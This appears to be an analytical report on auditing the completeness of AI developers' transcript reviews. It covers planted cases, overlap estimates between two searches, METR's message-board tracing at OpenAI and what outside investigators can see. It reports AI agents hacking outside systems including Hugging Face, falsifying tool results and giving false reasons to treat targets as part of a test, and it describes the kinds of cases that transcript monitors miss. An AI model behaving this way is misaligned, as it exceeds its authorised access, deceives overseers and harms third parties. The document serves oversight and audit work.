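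A test on planted cases could greatly overstate how much a monitor catches. The offline monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 run might have scored very well if Anthropic had tested it on a hundred planted cases in which no agent claimed to be in a simulation.

Someone who has not seen the scanner's instructions should therefore write the cases, and they should include some difficult kinds:

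- The agent attacks an outside machine through a script that prints no addresses.
- The agent gives a plausible but false reason for thinking that its target is part of the test.
- The harm takes up a few actions in the middle of a very long run.

Reviewers should report recall separately for each kind of incident. A scan could average 90% recall by finding every obvious break-in while missing every one whose transcript shows no addresses.

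A planted case also tests only the search stages it passes through. If reviewers add it after the first filter, they learn nothing about that filter. Planted cases also can't reveal that transcripts are missing from the list being searched. If Anthropic had added 100 test cases to its July set and found them all, it would still have missed the January break-in.

### Comparing two searches

Reviewers can use two searches of the same transcripts to estimate how many harms both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

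Suppose two teams search the same archive without seeing each other's results. Team A finds 12 harmful runs and Team B finds 9, with 6 runs on both lists. Team B found 6 of Team A's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all harmful runs. If its 9 finds are about half, there are about 18 in total. Together the teams found 15 different runs (12 + 9 − 6), so they missed about 3.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found 5 runs in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be about 22, with 6 missed by both. If they had found 7 in common, it would be about 15, with 1 missed by both.

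A more serious error occurs when both teams miss the same kind of run. Suppose the archive contains another 10 harmful runs that print no outside addresses, and both teams begin by filtering for addresses. Neither team can find any of the 10, so the estimate stays at 18 although the true total is 28. More generally, if the runs that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate will be too high if one team concentrates on hacking exercises and the other on web research, because their lists will share few runs even if together they have found nearly everything.

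Anthropic's two searches show how the method can mislead. The July review found three break-ins, and the September scan found those three and the January one. The formula gives an estimated total of four (3 × 4 ÷ 3), which would mean that none were missed. But the searches were not independent, because the people who designed the second knew what the first had found. Both also relied on Anthropic's understanding of what to look for, and probably on Claude's judgment.

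A more useful second search would use different people, a model from another developer and, if possible, different records. Outsiders have found some of OpenAI's cases in public scan reports and web archives, which don't share a transcript filter's weaknesses. If OpenAI published how many of those cases its own review had already found, readers could test that review's recall fairly well.

### How METR measured the gaps in its evidence

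The best completeness check in the 2026 cases came from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' message board. Agents had written every message on it, so a complete set of transcripts would show nearly all of them being written. The investigators could pick messages at random and see how many they could trace to a transcript.

Wijk and colleagues first ran this test on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only 3 of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced 6 of the 15. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. OpenAI thought this figure was slightly too low and concluded that Wijk and colleagues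 had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then provided a larger set, selected with a simple search for the message board's name, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another 6 to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 only rules out shares below about 95%, so "well over" is a best guess. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

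The larger set changed what the reviewers found. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool results. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this, and they added a search for tampering after noticing examples. If they had stopped after the second visit, their report would have left out one of its main findings.

This check could miss an agent that took part in the attack without using the main board, because the investigators sampled messages from that board and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for its name. The investigators found agents sharing files elsewhere, though they believe this was a small part of the communication.

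Other evaluators could run a similar check by picking 100 outside connections at random from their network logs and trying to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. If they could explain only 30, they would know before announcing any results that large parts of the record were missing.

### METR's scan of its own evaluations

METR also runs evaluations, some on unreleased models or models without the usual safeguards, so it could have had incidents of its own. In a post on 31 August about two attacks on its systems, METR (2026) said it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations. It promised a more detailed update "soon" but does not appear to have published one by late November.

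METR's wording is careful, since it describes the scan as initial and claims only to have no evidence at present. But it does not give the number of transcripts, the method or the definition of hacking, so readers cannot work out how much the scan might have missed. The possible answers vary widely. Suppose METR scanned every transcript:

| Recall of the scan | Hidden incidents needed before a clean result becomes unlikely (under 5%) |
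|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |

With a recall of 50%, for example, the scan would have a 25% chance of missing both incidents if there were two, but only a 3% chance of missing all of them if there were five. If METR scanned only a sample, the remaining transcripts could contain more incidents.

If METR has no known incidents from its own evaluations, it could test its scan on Anthropic's public transcript of the Mythos 5 run and variations on it. Flagging this one case would prove little by itself, but failing to flag it would be a clear warning that the scan may have missed similar incidents.

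The attacks described in the same post are a reason to check billing records too. In March, someone stole a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. METR explains that huge computing use and strange errors were normal in its evaluations. The theft shows how easily unusual activity can go unnoticed at an organisation that runs large tests, though it isn't evidence about METR's agents, since outsiders were responsible. Comparing the account's usage with a list of METR's own runs would have revealed a large amount of usage that didn't come from any of them.

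### What outside investigators may see

A developer's own figures are more credible if outsiders have checked them, but this depends on what the developer lets them see. METR's investigation at OpenAI and its agreement with Anthropic differ considerably:

| | At OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
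| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July onwards | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Access to staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes OpenAI as dictating the terms. That is fair for the dates and for publication, since OpenAI chose the period and could remove any non-public information from the report. It is less fair for the questions, since six of Wijk and colleagues' seven questions closely resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI also extended a planned two-day visit to six days in total and supplied more data when the investigators said theirs was incomplete.

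The larger problem is that the investigation was not about missed victims. Wijk and colleagues state in their summary that how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI had investigated it were out of scope. The investigation also excluded whether agents had used the message board to hack anyone besides Hugging Face. One of the twelve automated searches looked for organisations that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face, but the investigators read its results quickly and saw no major targets other than OpenAI. They had no time to read much of the output from several other searches. Their report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved but weak evidence about how many organisations they reached.

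The investigators also depended on OpenAI in less obvious ways. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to the OpenAI model they used for most of their reading. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them quote thirty publicly. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

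Anthropic's terms are better suited to finding missed cases because METR may look beyond the known incidents. Collecting transcripts for METR has already led Anthropic to discover the January break-in. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

METR's findings on the four incidents do not appear to be public yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

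According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. An earlier review had weaker terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though it redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

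Neither set of terms necessarily applies to the incident investigation. Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to protect information that could help competitors, and a count of harmful runs should contain little of that. The final report should still explain what Anthropic could remove and whether it removed anything that affects the count.

A small team can also read only so many transcripts. Anthropic later gave six METR researchers the same access as employees, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell may have a commercial interest in more auditing, but the arithmetic supports him. Six people working full time for eight weeks, each reading one transcript every ten minutes, would finish about 11,500. That is 8% of Anthropic's July set and a negligible share of the 481 million.

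Outsiders would do better to test the developer's search than to repeat it. They could choose the random sample, write the planted cases, or run a second search without seeing the results of the first. As The Decoder reports it, METR proposed in July that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Companies can't refer incidents that their own searches missed, and testing those searches would help fill this gap.

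### Questions from Congress

Some of the most useful questions about completeness have come from Greg Casar, the US representative who wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and in his second letter, dated 2 September, Casar listed questions that he felt it had not fully answered. Several of them bear directly on how much the July review missed:

- What period, models and kinds of evaluation did the 141,006 runs cover?
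- Could Anthropic confirm that the three incidents were the only ones?
- Did anyone keep network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them?
- How often in the past year had a model that Anthropic used internally acted outside its authorised container?
- What did Anthropic still not know about each incident?

Casar asked for full answers by 15 September. Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, written for a general audience, answered some of his questions. It disclosed the fourth incident, so the three were not the only ones, and it reported the results of follow-up experiments he had asked about. Casar had also complained that nobody outside the company could check its claims about safeguards without the logs. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now examine one of the seven harmful runs.

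The question of what the 141,006 runs covered turned out to be especially important, because a full description of the July set might have led someone to ask about the batch it left out. OpenAI has been clearer about coverage and has at least said that its review goes back to November 2025.

Whether network logs still exist matters just as much. Anthropic's July post mentions such logs, which suggests that there were some. If they still exist, Anthropic could use them for the kind of check that METR ran at OpenAI. If they don't, the transcripts may be the only record on the evaluator's side, and connections that left no trace in the text may be impossible to find.

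### What a published review should state

Readers can judge how complete a review is if the developer publishes the following:

- **Coverage:** the number of runs according to billing or infrastructure records, the number of transcripts searched, and the dates, models and kinds of task they include.
- **Definition:** the exact question the scanner applied, and the least serious action that counted as harm.
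- **Stages:** how many transcripts each stage passed on, and how many a person read.
- **Known cases:** how many the search found again, and whether its designers had already studied them.
- **Random checks:** how many unflagged transcripts people or models read, how they chose them and what they found.
- **Planted cases:** who wrote them, how varied they were and what share of each kind the search found.
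- **Other records:** which network logs or outside records the reviewers compared with the transcripts, and which no longer exist.
- **Outside scrutiny:** what the investigators could see, what was out of scope and what the developer could remove from their report.
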